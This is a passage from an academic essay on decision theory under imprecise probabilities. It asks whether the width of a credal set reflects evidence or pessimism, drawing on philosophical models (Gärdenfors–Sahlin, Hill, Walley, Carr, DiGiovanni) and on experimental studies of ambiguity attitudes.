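The charge of hidden pessimism also depends on its third premise, that evidence does not fix the width of a credal set, so someone has to choose it. If evidence determined which distributions belong in the set, a wide set would only reflect how little the agent knows. But if the width depends on the agent's attitude to risk, a critic can ask whether that attitude is simply pessimism.

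### Reliability thresholds

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave attitude to risk a formal role in a 1982 paper on unreliable probabilities. In their example, Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in match A well and expects an even contest. She knows nothing about the players in match B. In match C, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. If she had to name a single probability that the first player wins, she would probably say 1/2 for each match, although she has very different information about them.

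In their model, the agent starts with every distribution that is possible given what it knows. It ranks these distributions by reliability, which is how well its information supports each of them. It then sets a threshold ρ0, keeps the distributions p whose reliability ρ(p) is at least that high, and applies the worst-case rule to the resulting set:

M(ρ0) = all p with ρ(p) ≥ ρ0.

The ranking depends on the agent's information, but the threshold depends on how much *epistemic risk* the agent will take, meaning the risk of ignoring a distribution that should have counted. A more cautious agent sets a lower threshold and so works with a wider set.

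Suppose, for illustration, that the reliability of a probability p of heads is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls in a straight line to 0 at either extreme, so that

ρ(p) = 1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|.

The threshold ρ0 then admits every probability from ρ0/2 to 1 − ρ0/2. A threshold of 0.9 gives the interval from 0.45 to 0.55, and a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.25 to 0.75. The ticket that pays 10 on heads has a lower expectation of 5ρ0, so an agent who follows the worst-case rule prefers it to a guaranteed 4 only if the threshold is above 0.8. Lowering the threshold is therefore a way of being more pessimistic, as the critic claims.

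The evidence still matters a good deal. In match A, only probabilities near 1/2 are reliable, so almost any threshold gives Miss Julie a narrow set. In match B, no distribution has much more support than another, so she has little reason to exclude any. In match C, the plausible probabilities lie near 0 and near 1, and she has good reason to reject their even mixture, which is about 1/2. No threshold would produce that set from a ranking that peaks at 1/2, so her attitude to risk alone does not determine which probabilities she admits.

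### Stakes and confidence

In papers from 2013 onwards, Brian Hill developed a related model in which the agent has a nested family of credal sets instead of one. A small set represents everything the agent believes, including beliefs it holds with little confidence. Fewer beliefs are true of every member of a larger set, so a larger set represents only the beliefs the agent holds with more confidence. The model also includes the agent's cautiousness, which determines which set it uses for a decision with given stakes. Higher stakes call for more confidence, so the agent uses a set at least as large as it would at lower stakes.

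For example, an agent might be fairly confident that the probability of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55, and very confident that it is between 0.28 and 0.70. The agent uses the narrow interval when the ticket pays 10 on heads and the alternative is a certain 4, and the wide interval when both amounts are a thousand times larger. Under the worst-case rule, which Hill used in the 2013 version, the agent takes the ticket at low stakes and the certain amount at high stakes, even if it values money at face value. A less cautious agent with the same beliefs might use the narrow interval for both decisions.

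Hill's model separately represents how confident the agent is, through the family of sets, and how much confidence it wants before relying on a belief, through cautiousness. This supports the third premise, since the set used in a choice depends partly on taste. But Hill has also combined this model with a unanimity rule, under which the agent prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the relevant set. When the stakes are high, this rule does not settle the choice between the ticket and the certain amount, and the agent may prefer to defer it.

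### A set of information and the set used in choice

In both of these models the agent draws up the set itself. In a 2008 paper on attitudes towards imprecise information, Thibault Gajdos, Takashi Hayashi, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud instead assume that the agent is given a set of distributions, P, such as the possible compositions of an urn, and can compare bets made with different information. Under their axioms, the agent maps P to a set φ(P), contained in P or in the set of mixtures of its members, and applies the worst-case rule to φ(P). If two agents have the same utility function, the one with the larger φ(P) is more averse to imprecise information.

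A special case of the model has a single number for this attitude. The agent shrinks P towards its centre by a factor λ between 0 and 1, which gives each option a the score

λ · Low(a) + (1 − λ) · (the expected value of a at the centre of P).

For an interval, the centre is the midpoint. If the agent learns that the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70 and has λ = 0.5, it acts on the interval from 0.385 to 0.595, and the ticket scores 3.85. A Hurwicz agent with α = 0.75 who uses the whole interval gives the ticket the same score, because λ corresponds to 2α − 1 in the exchange between width and α described earlier.

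The model separates the effects of information and attitude on the width more clearly than the critic's premise does. Information determines the widest set the agent can use, and attitude determines how much of that set the agent uses. If the agent receives a single distribution, attitude cannot affect the width.

### The same attitudes without the worst-case rule

Gärdenfors and Sahlin, Gajdos and his co-authors, and Hill in his 2013 version all apply the worst-case rule, so their results don't show what happens when attitude sets the width and the agent then uses E-admissibility or maximality. We can test this by comparing the ticket on heads first with a guaranteed 4 and then with a guaranteed 6. In the high-stakes case of Hill's model, all the amounts are a thousand times larger.

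| Setting | Interval for heads | Worst-case choice, ticket or 4 | Permissible, ticket or 4 | Permissible, ticket or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability threshold 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.55 | ticket | ticket | 6 |
| Reliability threshold 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 4 | either | either |
| Low stakes | 0.45 to 0.55 | ticket | ticket | 6 |
| High stakes | 0.28 to 0.70 | 4 | either | either |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.406 to 0.574 | ticket | ticket | 6 |
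| λ = 0.8 | 0.322 to 0.658 | 4 | either | either |

In each pair of rows, the more cautious setting makes the worst-case agent give up the ticket for a certain 4. Under the set-valued rules, the same change also means that the agent no longer has to take the certain 6. Agents who follow these rules do have an attitude that affects what they may do, namely a reluctance to rank options on weakly supported beliefs. It applies equally to beliefs that favour the certain amount and beliefs that favour the ticket.

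Feeling this reluctance is a separate attitude from wanting the safer option once the choice is open. A critic might answer that anyone who has the first attitude will also have the second, and many people may well have both. But an agent needs a tie-breaking rule of the kind discussed in the previous section to get from the first to the second.

### What data fix, and what they leave to a parameter

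Defenders of the evidential view hold that the width of a credal set should reflect only the evidence. Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) is a good test of this view because it uses a fixed formula to turn a record of trials into an interval.

Suppose an agent has seen n successes in N trials and wants the probability of success on the next. A standard Bayesian approach begins with a prior distribution that has a mean t and a strength s, where s is the number of trials the prior counts for. The probability of success on the next trial is then

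(n + s · t) / (N + s).

The result depends on t, and an agent who has seen no trials has no grounds for choosing it. Walley therefore keeps s fixed and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, which gives the interval

[n/(N + s), (n + s)/(N + s)].

It is as if the agent added s imaginary trials to the record and allowed that anything from none to all of them had been successes. The two values of s that Walley discussed most are 1 and 2:

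| Record | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| no trials | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.583 to 0.750 |
| 70 successes in 100 | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0.686 to 0.706 |

The data determine where the interval lies and account for most of its narrowing, while s determines how quickly it narrows. After N trials the interval's width is s/(N + s), so with no trials it runs from 0 to 1 whatever s is. Choosing s = 2 instead of s = 1 makes the largest difference after one or two trials, when it widens the interval by 1/6. The difference falls to about 0.08 after ten trials and about 0.01 after a hundred, when the two intervals nearly coincide. In proportion, however, the gap grows, and after many trials the interval for s = 2 is almost exactly twice as wide.

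Under the worst-case rule, s is a pessimism parameter. Walley's interval is equivalent to a contaminated set that gives weight s/(N + s) to an arbitrary distribution and the remaining weight to the observed frequency. A worst-case agent puts the weight s/(N + s) on the worst outcome. After 7 successes in 10, a ticket that pays 10 on the next success has a lower expectation of 6.36 with s = 1 and 5.83 with s = 2, so the agent switches to a certain 6 once s passes 5/3. After 70 successes in 100, the agent would switch only if s passed 16⅔, which is far above the values Walley recommended, so none of those values would change the choice.

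Walley gave reasons for keeping s small. The interval shrinks to half its initial width after s trials, because s/(N + s) equals 1/2 when N = s, and an agent who needed hundreds of trials to halve the width would hardly learn. He also wanted the interval to include the probabilities given by the usual Bayesian priors for ignorance. After 7 successes in 10 trials, a uniform prior gives 8/12, or 0.667, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 7.5/11, or 0.682. Both intervals in the table contain these two values. Walley also argued that s should not depend on how many categories the analyst uses, so that dividing failures into several kinds leaves the interval for success unchanged.

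These reasons rule out extreme values but do not decide between 1 and 2. Covering the answers of other methods is a convention among statisticians, though a sensible one. How fast an agent should let data narrow its opinion is closer to a question of caution. The evidential view is therefore right about most of the width when there are many trials. The critic's premise holds for the rest, which matters most when there are few trials.

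### Does a set only move the arbitrary choice?

One argument for credal sets is that any single probability would be arbitrary. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that sets face the same problem. She uses an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence does not seem to favour 0.44 over 0.78 or 0.21 as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. But if a defender of sets answers with the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, Carr asks what in the evidence could favour that interval over one that ends at 0.80001.

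With two successes in three trials, Walley's formula would give an interval of 0.5 to 0.75 if s = 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 if s = 2. But the agent would have to choose s, and the formula also assumes that the objects are trials of the same kind. The agent has little reason to believe that about three strange objects.

One reply Carr considers is that a defender of sets could be permissive and allow both intervals. But a defender of precise probabilities could answer the original complaint equally well by allowing several precise answers. The defender of sets would also have to draw a boundary between allowed and forbidden intervals, which raises the same question again.

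Another reply is that the agent should admit every probability that could be the objective chance, given the evidence. The philosopher James Joyce recommends this for a coin from a factory that can produce any bias, where it gives the interval from 0 to 1. Carr objects that people almost never know objective chances, so they would have the widest possible interval for nearly everything they are unsure about. Excluding chances that are surely wrong, such as a 0.9 chance of heads for an ordinary coin, does not solve this problem, because there is no definite point at which the chances one can rule out begin.

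The reply Carr takes most seriously is that rational opinions are vague. A set either includes a distribution or excludes it, but an agent could instead give distributions different weights, with less weight near the edges. Carr points out that the agent could then average the distributions by weight and maximise expected utility. She suggests that the weight on a distribution is best understood as the agent's confidence that the evidence supports it. On that reading, the agent has precise probabilities and is uncertain which probabilities are rational, so the set is redundant.

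This last step is less secure than the rest, because an agent can use weights without averaging. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung propose a rule that multiplies an option's regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. With equal weights on the river authority's four value hypotheses, it picks Leave, as the regret rule in the previous section did. If the authority gives u4 a weight of w and the others a weight of 1, Modify's largest weighted regret is 20w when w is above 0.15, and Leave's is 10 when w is at most 5/6, so the authority modifies the plan when w is below 0.5. This way, the authority can make u4 count for less without dropping it or averaging. But someone still has to choose w, so the choice is still arbitrary, though more gradual.

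Carr does not claim to have refuted every defence of sets, and her own view leaves a similar question open. She holds that agents with murky evidence should be uncertain about which precise probabilities are rational, and she deliberately does not say which ones to adopt. An agent on this view has no credal set whose width could hide pessimism, but still acts on some precise probability, and someone who dislikes the ticket could choose a low one.

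Her argument also bears on another way of fixing the width. In a note on Walley, Carr distinguishes two interpretations of a credal set. On the exhaustive interpretation, the set completely describes the agent's opinion, and Walley admits that this demands discriminations as precise as those in the Bayesian theory. On the incomplete interpretation, which he generally uses, the set may be wide because the agent's opinion is not yet fully known. If engineers have told the river authority only that the chance of a major flood is between 0.28 and 0.70, another hour of questions might narrow the interval. Its width then depends partly on when the questions stopped, which is neither evidence about floods nor an attitude to risk. Under a worst-case rule, stopping early would still make the authority more cautious.

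### Vague boundaries

In the essay *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni accepts that the exact boundaries of a set are arbitrary but denies that this makes sets as arbitrary as single probabilities. For example, an agent who finds serious arguments on both sides might put the probability that pausing AI development would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe between 0.45 and 0.65. DiGiovanni would not insist that 0.42 is definitely outside the interval, or that 0.5 is definitely inside it. He regards the interval as an imperfect model of a vague opinion, which is needed because decision rules require definite inputs. He argues that having to make some choices arbitrarily is no reason to make all of them that way.

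How much arbitrariness a credal set avoids depends on what is compared. For a ticket that pays 10, moving an endpoint of the interval from 0.65 to 0.66 changes the verdict when the certain alternative is worth between 6.5 and 6.6. Moving a single probability by 0.01 affects a range of the same size, so on this measure the interval is no less arbitrary, and it has two endpoints to get wrong. The difference is in how much each choice could reasonably have varied. If every number from 0.45 to 0.65 has an equal claim to be the agent's single probability, picking one decides every choice in which the certain amount is between 4.5 and 6.5. The endpoints may be uncertain by only a few hundredths each. Moving an endpoint also changes the verdict only between requiring one option and permitting both, whereas moving a single probability can change which option is required.

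In reply to a comment on *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. An agent applies vague principles, such as fit with the evidence and a preference for simpler hypotheses. *Formalization arbitrariness* comes from having to express the result in exact numbers. *Epistemic arbitrariness* comes from adding something the principles do not support at all, such as a precise balance between conflicting arguments. He thinks an interval involves only the first kind, while a single probability often involves both.

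DiGiovanni was answering a commenter who had suggested that the boundary might be partly an ethical matter. The commenter proposed treating expected value maximisation as one criterion among several, which deserves less weight when the answer depends heavily on probabilities that are hard to pin down. An agent might then rely more on moral rules that do not use expected value, or on a narrower range of effects. The commenter finds an arbitrary boundary easier to accept in ethics, where people may have some freedom to choose what they care about. DiGiovanni prefers to settle what to believe before asking what to do, and worries that looking only at a narrow range of effects would need its own justification.

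If the commenter is right, attitude helps to set the width, which supports the third premise. But that attitude is a dislike of acting on fragile probabilities, and it need not lead to a constant option. For instance, someone who gives less weight to expected value and more to a duty to rescue might attempt a risky rescue that a pessimist would avoid.

The exchange ends without agreement about where the boundary comes from. The commenter asks what non-arbitrary standard an agent could use to decide when to trust an intuition about how to weigh arguments and when to suspend judgment. DiGiovanni answers that an opinion should be narrow in proportion to the weight of evidence, but concedes that this is not an objective measure. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, similarly objects that it is unclear at what point an agent's understanding of a problem becomes too coarse for its best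 guess to be worth trusting. Buhler adds that some cases are clear, such as a contrived choice in which one button is guaranteed to be catastrophic overall. A vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side, so its vagueness shows at most that convention settles the cases in between.

### Do only the endpoints count?

DiGiovanni combines credal sets with maximality. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, hosted *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) for responses to his work. Two entries, both published on 17 August 2026, objected to maximality.

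One entry objects that maximality ignores most of the interval. Suppose an agent can support a pause, oppose it or do neither, and uses the interval from 0.45 to 0.65. Supporting is better than the other two options at 0.65 and worse than both at 0.45, so the rule permits all three. The entry concludes that the two endpoints alone would give the same result, and that the agent has the same permitted options as one with exactly even odds. This would defeat one purpose of the interval, which was to record that the evidence leans towards a pause.

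The claim about endpoints is correct for maximality, since adding mixtures of a set's members never changes which options are maximal, but it is false for E-admissibility. Suppose that supporting a pause is worth 1 if a pause lowers the risk and −1 if it raises the risk, that opposing a pause is worth the reverse, and that either campaign costs 0.05. Doing neither is worth 0, and is the best option when the probability that a pause lowers the risk is between 0.475 and 0.525. At 0.45, opposing has an expected value of 0.05, and at 0.65, supporting has an expected value of 0.25. Doing neither is therefore E-admissible if the credal set is the whole interval from 0.45 to 0.65, but not if it contains only the endpoints.

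Maximality also preserves the direction in which the evidence leans. If we leave out the costs and the agent chooses only between supporting and doing neither, supporting is worth between −0.1 and 0.3. Any extra benefit above 0.1 then makes supporting obligatory, but only an extra cost above 0.3 rules it out. With the mirror-image interval, from 0.35 to 0.55, the two thresholds swap. For an agent with exactly even odds, any extra benefit makes supporting obligatory and any extra cost rules it out. All three agents may choose either option when nothing is added, but what they may choose differs in many other cases.

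An earlier discussion, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, contains a similar complaint about a forecaster who reports a range from 10% to 40%. The critic thinks the forecaster should have combined the analysis into one figure, or said under what conditions the low and high figures apply. The reply was that the complaint applies to imprecise probabilities themselves, not to maximality. That seems right, since a reader who insists on one figure would be just as dissatisfied with any other rule that uses the range.

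The 2026 entry also suggests that a defender could recast maximality as a principle of caution, on which an agent chooses an action only if its most pessimistic plausible case is better than the most optimistic plausible case for any alternative. In symbols, a must satisfy

Low(a) > Up(b) for every alternative b.

The recast principle is *interval dominance*, a stricter test than maximality, although it looks like a one-line statement of the critic's charge. If the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, the ticket plus 0.1 is better than the ticket alone at every probability in that range, so maximality requires the agent to take it. Interval dominance does not, because the worst case for the ticket plus 0.1 is 2.9, which is below the plain ticket's best case of 7.

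Even this stricter principle does not favour constant options. A sure amount k passes the test against the ticket only if k is above the ticket's upper expectation, and the ticket passes only if its lower expectation is above k. Widening the interval makes both conditions harder to meet. The principle's caution applies to choosing any action without a decisive case, and when no action has one, the outcome depends on the default, as it did for the river authority.

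### Trimmed maximality

The other entry starts from DiGiovanni's admission that the boundaries of credal sets are vague. Suppose almost every distribution in a set ranks A above B, often by a wide margin, and one distribution at the edge ranks B slightly ahead. Maximality then does not require A, so the agent loses guidance because of a distribution that, on DiGiovanni's account, may not definitely belong in the set. The entry argues that this is worse than the arbitrariness sets were supposed to reduce, since a vague boundary has an all-or-nothing effect on the verdict.

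The entry proposes *trimmed maximality* as a remedy. On this rule, A is preferred to B if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set except those in a small, symmetric margin at its boundary. The entry acknowledges that the size of the margin is also arbitrary, but argues that trimming nothing, as ordinary maximality does, is a choice too, and one that lets the least plausible distribution block a verdict as easily as the most plausible.

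The complaint has force, but the remedy only moves the parameter. If the interval runs from a to b and the margin at each end is t, trimmed maximality on [a, b] gives exactly the same verdicts as ordinary maximality on

[a + t, b − t].

The distributions in the margin play no part in any comparison, so they might as well not be in the set. In the example of the pause without campaign costs, trimming 0.04 from each end leaves the interval from 0.49 to 0.61, and all three options remain permissible. Trimming 0.06 leaves 0.51 to 0.59, and the agent must support the pause. A small change in the margin can still change the verdict abruptly, and the verdict now depends on the distribution at the edge of the trimmed interval. An agent who thinks the outer distributions have too little support to count could instead set a higher reliability threshold, as Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed, and apply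 maximality to the remaining distributions.

Trimming does not favour risky options either. With the interval from 0.45 to 0.65, the ticket that pays 10 is worth between 4.5 and 6.5, so both options are permissible whether the alternative is a certain 4.6 or a certain 6.4. After trimming 0.02 from each end, the ticket is worth between 4.7 and 6.3, so the agent must choose the ticket over a certain 4.6 and a certain 6.4 over the ticket.

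An agent might instead prefer A to B whenever A does better under all but a few members of the set, whichever members those are. This would differ from narrowing the set, because the ignored members are not fixed in advance. The rule is tempting for a list of value hypotheses, which has no edge to trim. If the river authority allows one exception, Build and Modify each beat Leave under three of the four hypotheses, so Leave is no longer permissible. The authority would be ignoring u3 when it compares Build with Leave, even though Build is worth −20 under u3, and ignoring u4 when it compares Modify with Leave.

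However, comparisons of this kind can go round in a circle. Suppose there are three options and three hypotheses:

| Option | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If one option can beat another despite doing worse under one hypothesis, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no option is permissible. Ordinary maximality, which requires unanimity, permits all three. With a finite number of options it always permits at least one, so narrowing the credal set does not create the problem that giving up unanimity does.

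The entry drew one reply, a request for an example of an action that the trimmed rule would recommend. The entry had conceded that many comparisons about the far future would remain undecided, because the disagreement over them runs through the middle of the set. According to Aldred's *Results* (2026), the competition received 76 essays. The judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw some promise in the winning approaches but had not significantly changed their minds.

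### How much of the third premise survives

Evidence does limit width. A record of 70 successes in 100 trials leaves very little room for choice under any value of s that Walley took seriously. Sometimes the evidence even fixes the endpoints exactly. The description of the balls in Ellsberg's urn implies that the probability of green lies between 0 and 2/3, though an agent might act on a smaller set, as in the model of Gajdos and his co-authors.

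A weaker version of the premise is still true. Outside such cases, evidence usually leaves part of the width open, and people settle the rest by choosing a threshold, a value of s or a point at which to stop asking questions. Evidence leaves the most open for value hypotheses. Measurements of the river can change how much Build is worth under u4, but no number of measurements can test, as a run of trials would, whether u4 is right about what is worth pursuing. The authority can still give reasons for admitting or excluding u4, such as its fit with considered moral judgments, but those reasons provide no formula for how many hypotheses to keep.

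The charge succeeds only if the part of the width that evidence leaves open also expresses pessimism, but under a set-valued rule the same choice of width can serve opposite wishes. After 7 successes in 10 trials, an agent who wants to be free to take a certain 6 over the ticket has a motive to set s at 2 instead of 1, because this reduces the ticket's lower expectation from 6.36 to 5.83. An agent who wants to be free to take the ticket over a certain 7.4 has a motive to do the same, because it also raises the ticket's upper expectation from 7.27 to 7.50.

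## Telling width from pessimism in people's choices

When people bet on two colours in unknown proportions, we cannot tell the width of their credal set from their pessimism, α, by observing their choices. If the choices suggest a wide set, a narrower set with a higher α explains them equally well. With more colours, there is usually no such substitute, so width is not just pessimism, and researchers can try to estimate the two separately.

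### Bets on unlikely and likely colours

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, surveyed 3,258 members of a representative internet panel of US households. Participants chose between two boxes of 100 purple and orange balls, and won $15 if a purple ball was drawn from the box they chose. They could see that Box K held 50 of each color, but not the proportions in Box U. If they chose Box K, its chance of winning was lowered to 25% for the next round, and if they chose Box U, Box K's chance was raised to 75%. Up to four rounds of choices narrowed down each person's *matching probability*, the known chance of winning that the person finds exactly as good as a bet on Box U.

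Two more sets of questions used boxes with ten colours. Purple was the only winning colour in one set and the only losing colour in the other. All participants knew that the researchers would play out one of their choices for real money, and 1,590 of them won the $15.

Dimmock and colleagues fitted the Hurwicz rule on a contaminated set to these answers. They write δ for the degree of contamination, called ε earlier, and π for the reference probability of winning. If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, the earlier Hurwicz formula for a contaminated set gives the matching probability m:

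m = (1 − δ) · π + (1 − α) · δ.

The utility of $15 cancels out of the comparison, so the researchers did not need to measure risk aversion. They took π to be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 because people have no reason to expect one colour more than another. The slope of m against π gives δ, and the height of the line then gives α. One question would not be enough to separate δ from α, because a matching probability of about 0.475 at π = 0.5 fits both α = 0.56 with δ = 0.40 and a pure worst-case agent with δ = 0.05.

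The table classifies people as averse if they first chose Box K, seeking if they chose Box U, and neutral if they were indifferent. The last column gives the probabilities in the fitted set.

| Winning colours | Averse | Seeking | Neutral | Average m | Fitted interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 19% | 60% | 22% | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| 1 of 2 | 52% | 38% | 10% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
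| 9 of 10 | 58% | 30% | 13% | 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.94 |

Among the 2,991 people who answered every question and took at least two minutes, the estimates are α = 0.56 and δ = 0.40. The typical respondent therefore puts a weight of 0.60 on the reference distribution, 0.40 × 0.56 = 0.22 on the worst outcome and 0.18 on the best. The data clearly reject the worst-case model, in which an agent with the same δ would put 0.40 on the worst outcome and nothing on the best.

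They also show that a wider interval can make Box U, the unknown box, either more or less attractive. With one winning colour in ten, the fitted interval extends 0.04 below the reference probability and 0.36 above it, so doubt about the reference makes Box U more attractive. With nine winning colours, the same doubt makes it less attractive. Raising a pessimism parameter could not produce the first effect, because it could never move anyone from the known box to the unknown one.

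The worst-case rule fails here whatever the shape of the set. If people do not care which colour wins, all ten colours have the same lower probability, and it cannot exceed 0.1 because the ten probabilities sum to 1. A worst-case agent would therefore never prefer a bet on one hidden colour to a known 10% chance, but 60% of respondents did. Dimmock and colleagues checked the assumption that people do not care which colour wins in a separate two-colour survey, where fewer than 1% of those who could change their winning colour did.

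The estimate of α also depends little on the contamination formula. Suppose one person gave the average answers, 0.241 for one colour in ten and 0.710 for nine in ten, and followed the Hurwicz rule with any set that gives each colour the same range, from l to u. Then

αl + (1 − α)u = 0.241

α(1 − u) + (1 − α)(1 − l) = 0.710.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives l + u = 0.531, and adding them gives (2α − 1)(u − l) = 0.049. When one colour's probability is u, each of the other nine has probability at least l, so u + 9l cannot exceed 1. This keeps l between 0 and 0.059, which puts α between 0.546 and 0.559 and the interval's length between 0.41 and 0.53. Under the Hurwicz rule, a narrow set with strong pessimism therefore cannot explain these averages.

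Individual answers are much noisier. Two check questions repeated earlier comparisons with slightly different odds, and 42% of respondents contradicted themselves at least once. Limiting the sample to the 1,232 people who passed both checks barely changes the estimates, which become α = 0.55 and δ = 0.45. Neither number is a fixed trait, because both shift with question order. People who had just answered questions about known risks had a higher α, by 0.07 to 0.13 depending on the sample, and a higher δ, by about 0.05.

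Dimmock and colleagues also find that people who perceive more ambiguity (a higher δ) tend to dislike it more (a higher α), with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4. This gives the critic some support. However, the correlation is well below 1, and more risk-averse people have a higher α but not a higher δ. The estimated α falls to 0.46 for hypothetical losses, assuming δ stays the same.

### Asking people for their intervals

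A flat line of matching probabilities may come from a credal set, or from someone responding too little to differences in likelihood and treating both 10% and 90% as closer to 50% than they are. Economists call the second *likelihood insensitivity*, and some theories explain it by how people weight events rather than by what they believe. In the model that Dimmock and colleagues fitted, insensitivity and δ are the same number, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

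Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, therefore measured intervals separately from choices. He recruited 126 people, nearly all students, and analysed data from 113 after excluding those who responded erratically. Participants bet, for a prize of 10 euros, on how much the average temperature would change from one day to the next, either four days or eight weeks ahead. In one version, the three events were a fall of more than 1.8°C, a rise of more than 1.8°C, and anything in between. Henkel elicited matching probabilities for each event and for each pair of events.

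Participants also gave a best guess for the probability of each event and moved a slider to show how precise the guess was. Each step of the slider widened an interval around the guess by one percentage point on either side. Henkel did not pay for these answers, because nobody can check them against a true value.

If s is the average matching probability for single events and c the average for pairs, the two indices of behaviour are

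insensitivity = 1 − 3(c − s)

aversion = 1 − c − s.

Someone who matched single events at 1/3 and pairs at 2/3 would score 0 on both. The averages for the 1.8°C version were:

| Measure | Four days ahead | Eight weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stated interval | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Insensitivity | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Aversion | −0.13 | −0.14 |

Solving for s and c shows that the longer delay raised the average matching probability from about 0.475 to 0.513 for single events and lowered it from about 0.655 to 0.627 for pairs. As people became less sure of the probabilities, they valued bets on one event more and bets on two events less. If their wider intervals had simply made them more pessimistic, both averages would have fallen.

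Individual changes fit this pattern. The quarter of participants whose stated intervals widened most became much more insensitive, by 0.47 on average, while insensitivity hardly changed in the quarter whose intervals changed least. Across all the data, interval length has a correlation of 0.50 with insensitivity and −0.02 with aversion.

Width and α may still be related despite that last figure, because Henkel's aversion index equals (2α − 1) times the width in the fitted model. His result is therefore compatible with the positive correlation that Dimmock and colleagues find between α and δ. The stated intervals are also an imperfect measure of the width behind the choices. Under the contamination model, interval length should equal insensitivity, but the two differed by about 0.3 on average and were within 0.1 of each other for only 16% to 27% of participants. The experiment is better evidence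 that changes in perceived ambiguity change behaviour than that participants' stated intervals match the exact sets they use.

### Comparisons that a person never reverses

Ghirardato and colleagues recover a credal set from choices without assuming a formula for it. They use unambiguous preferences, which never reverse when the person mixes both options with a third.

Suppose that someone facing Ellsberg's urn prefers a bet on red, which has a known probability of 1/3, to a bet on green. An experimenter then mixes each bet with a bet on blue, using a fair coin to decide which of the two counts. The mixture of green and blue wins with a known probability of 1/3, while the mixture of red and blue wins with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. If the person now prefers the mixture of green and blue, mixing has reversed the preference for red, so at least one distribution in the person's set must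 make green more likely than red. Exactly one closed, convex set of distributions represents the preferences that mixing never reverses.

The value a person places on an option always lies between the option's lower and upper expectations over the credal set recovered from their choices. The person's attitude determines where in that range the value falls, and this position gives a weight on the worst case. The weight can differ between options, but it must be the same for any two options whose expectations rank the members of the set in the same order.

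This separation needs strong assumptions. The person must be able to rank every pair of options, and mixing both options with the same constant must never change their ranking. An agent in Hill's model uses a wider set when the stakes are higher, and so breaks the second condition by taking the ticket at low stakes and the certain amount at high stakes. Ghirardato and colleagues also attribute every violation of the independence principle to ambiguity. People often violate it even when they know all the probabilities, and the method then makes their sets look too wide. An experiment could also make the sets look too narrow, because it can try only a few mixtures and will miss some reversals.

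Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2012), in *Ambiguity in the Small and in the Large*, drop the condition about constants, but this makes the recovered set harder to interpret. In one example with two states, a person ranks most options by expected value at even odds and looks at the smaller payment only when an option's two payments are nearly equal. Yet the recovered set contains every possible distribution. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi decline to say whether such a set reflects beliefs, attitudes or both.

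### Letting people leave a comparison open

People who follow E-admissibility or maximality without a tie-breaking rule do not rank every pair of options, so a method that assumes they do cannot describe them. Some experiments look for these incomplete rankings directly.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, had participants compare a bet on an urn of unknown composition with lotteries whose odds they knew, and let them randomise between the two. Someone who ranks every pair of options, and whose rankings do not change when both options are mixed with a constant, should be indifferent at one lottery at most. About half of the participants chose to randomise between the bet and the lottery for a range of lotteries.

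Such people might still have complete preferences and randomise to hedge their bets. But then they should be willing to pay to randomise, so a second experiment measured how much they would pay. Cettolin and Riedl conclude that about half of their subjects behaved as if they had incomplete preferences based on a set of distributions, and that mistakes and distorted probabilities do not explain the pattern.

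In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked their 639 main participants to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them equally or answer "I don't know". An algorithm used the rankings to predict which gamble each person would prefer in a new comparison. It did not use "I don't know" answers, which gave participants a reason not to guess.

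Although 39% of participants left at least one comparison open, open comparisons made up only about 3% of the total. Uncertain beliefs explain little of this. Among people who were unsure of the probability of a verb, 43% left something open, compared with 36% of those who were sure. One participant was certain that the probability was 0.40 and still could not rank 14 pairs. The share was also the same in another group, whom Nielsen and Rigotti told the exact probability. They conclude that the main cause is people's uncertainty about how much risk they are willing to accept, which corresponds to a set of utility functions. An experimenter who attributed every open comparison to a wide set of probabilities would therefore overestimate that set's width.

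Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the algorithm did not give people a strict incentive to answer truthfully, and that people could not teach it that they preferred to randomise. In their own experiment, 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, students named a known chance of winning that they considered as good as the bet, or a range of such chances. If a randomly drawn lottery's chance of winning fell within the range, a fair draw decided whether the student received the lottery or the bet. Students also chose between the two bets, and could choose to randomise.

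Suppose a student gives a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets. Someone would naturally give these answers if they thought the probability that the left shape is larger lies in that interval and ranked options only when every distribution agrees. The answers conflict with the worst-case rule and the Hurwicz rule, which both predict a single number for each bet, and with a much broader class of complete preferences that allow for hedging.

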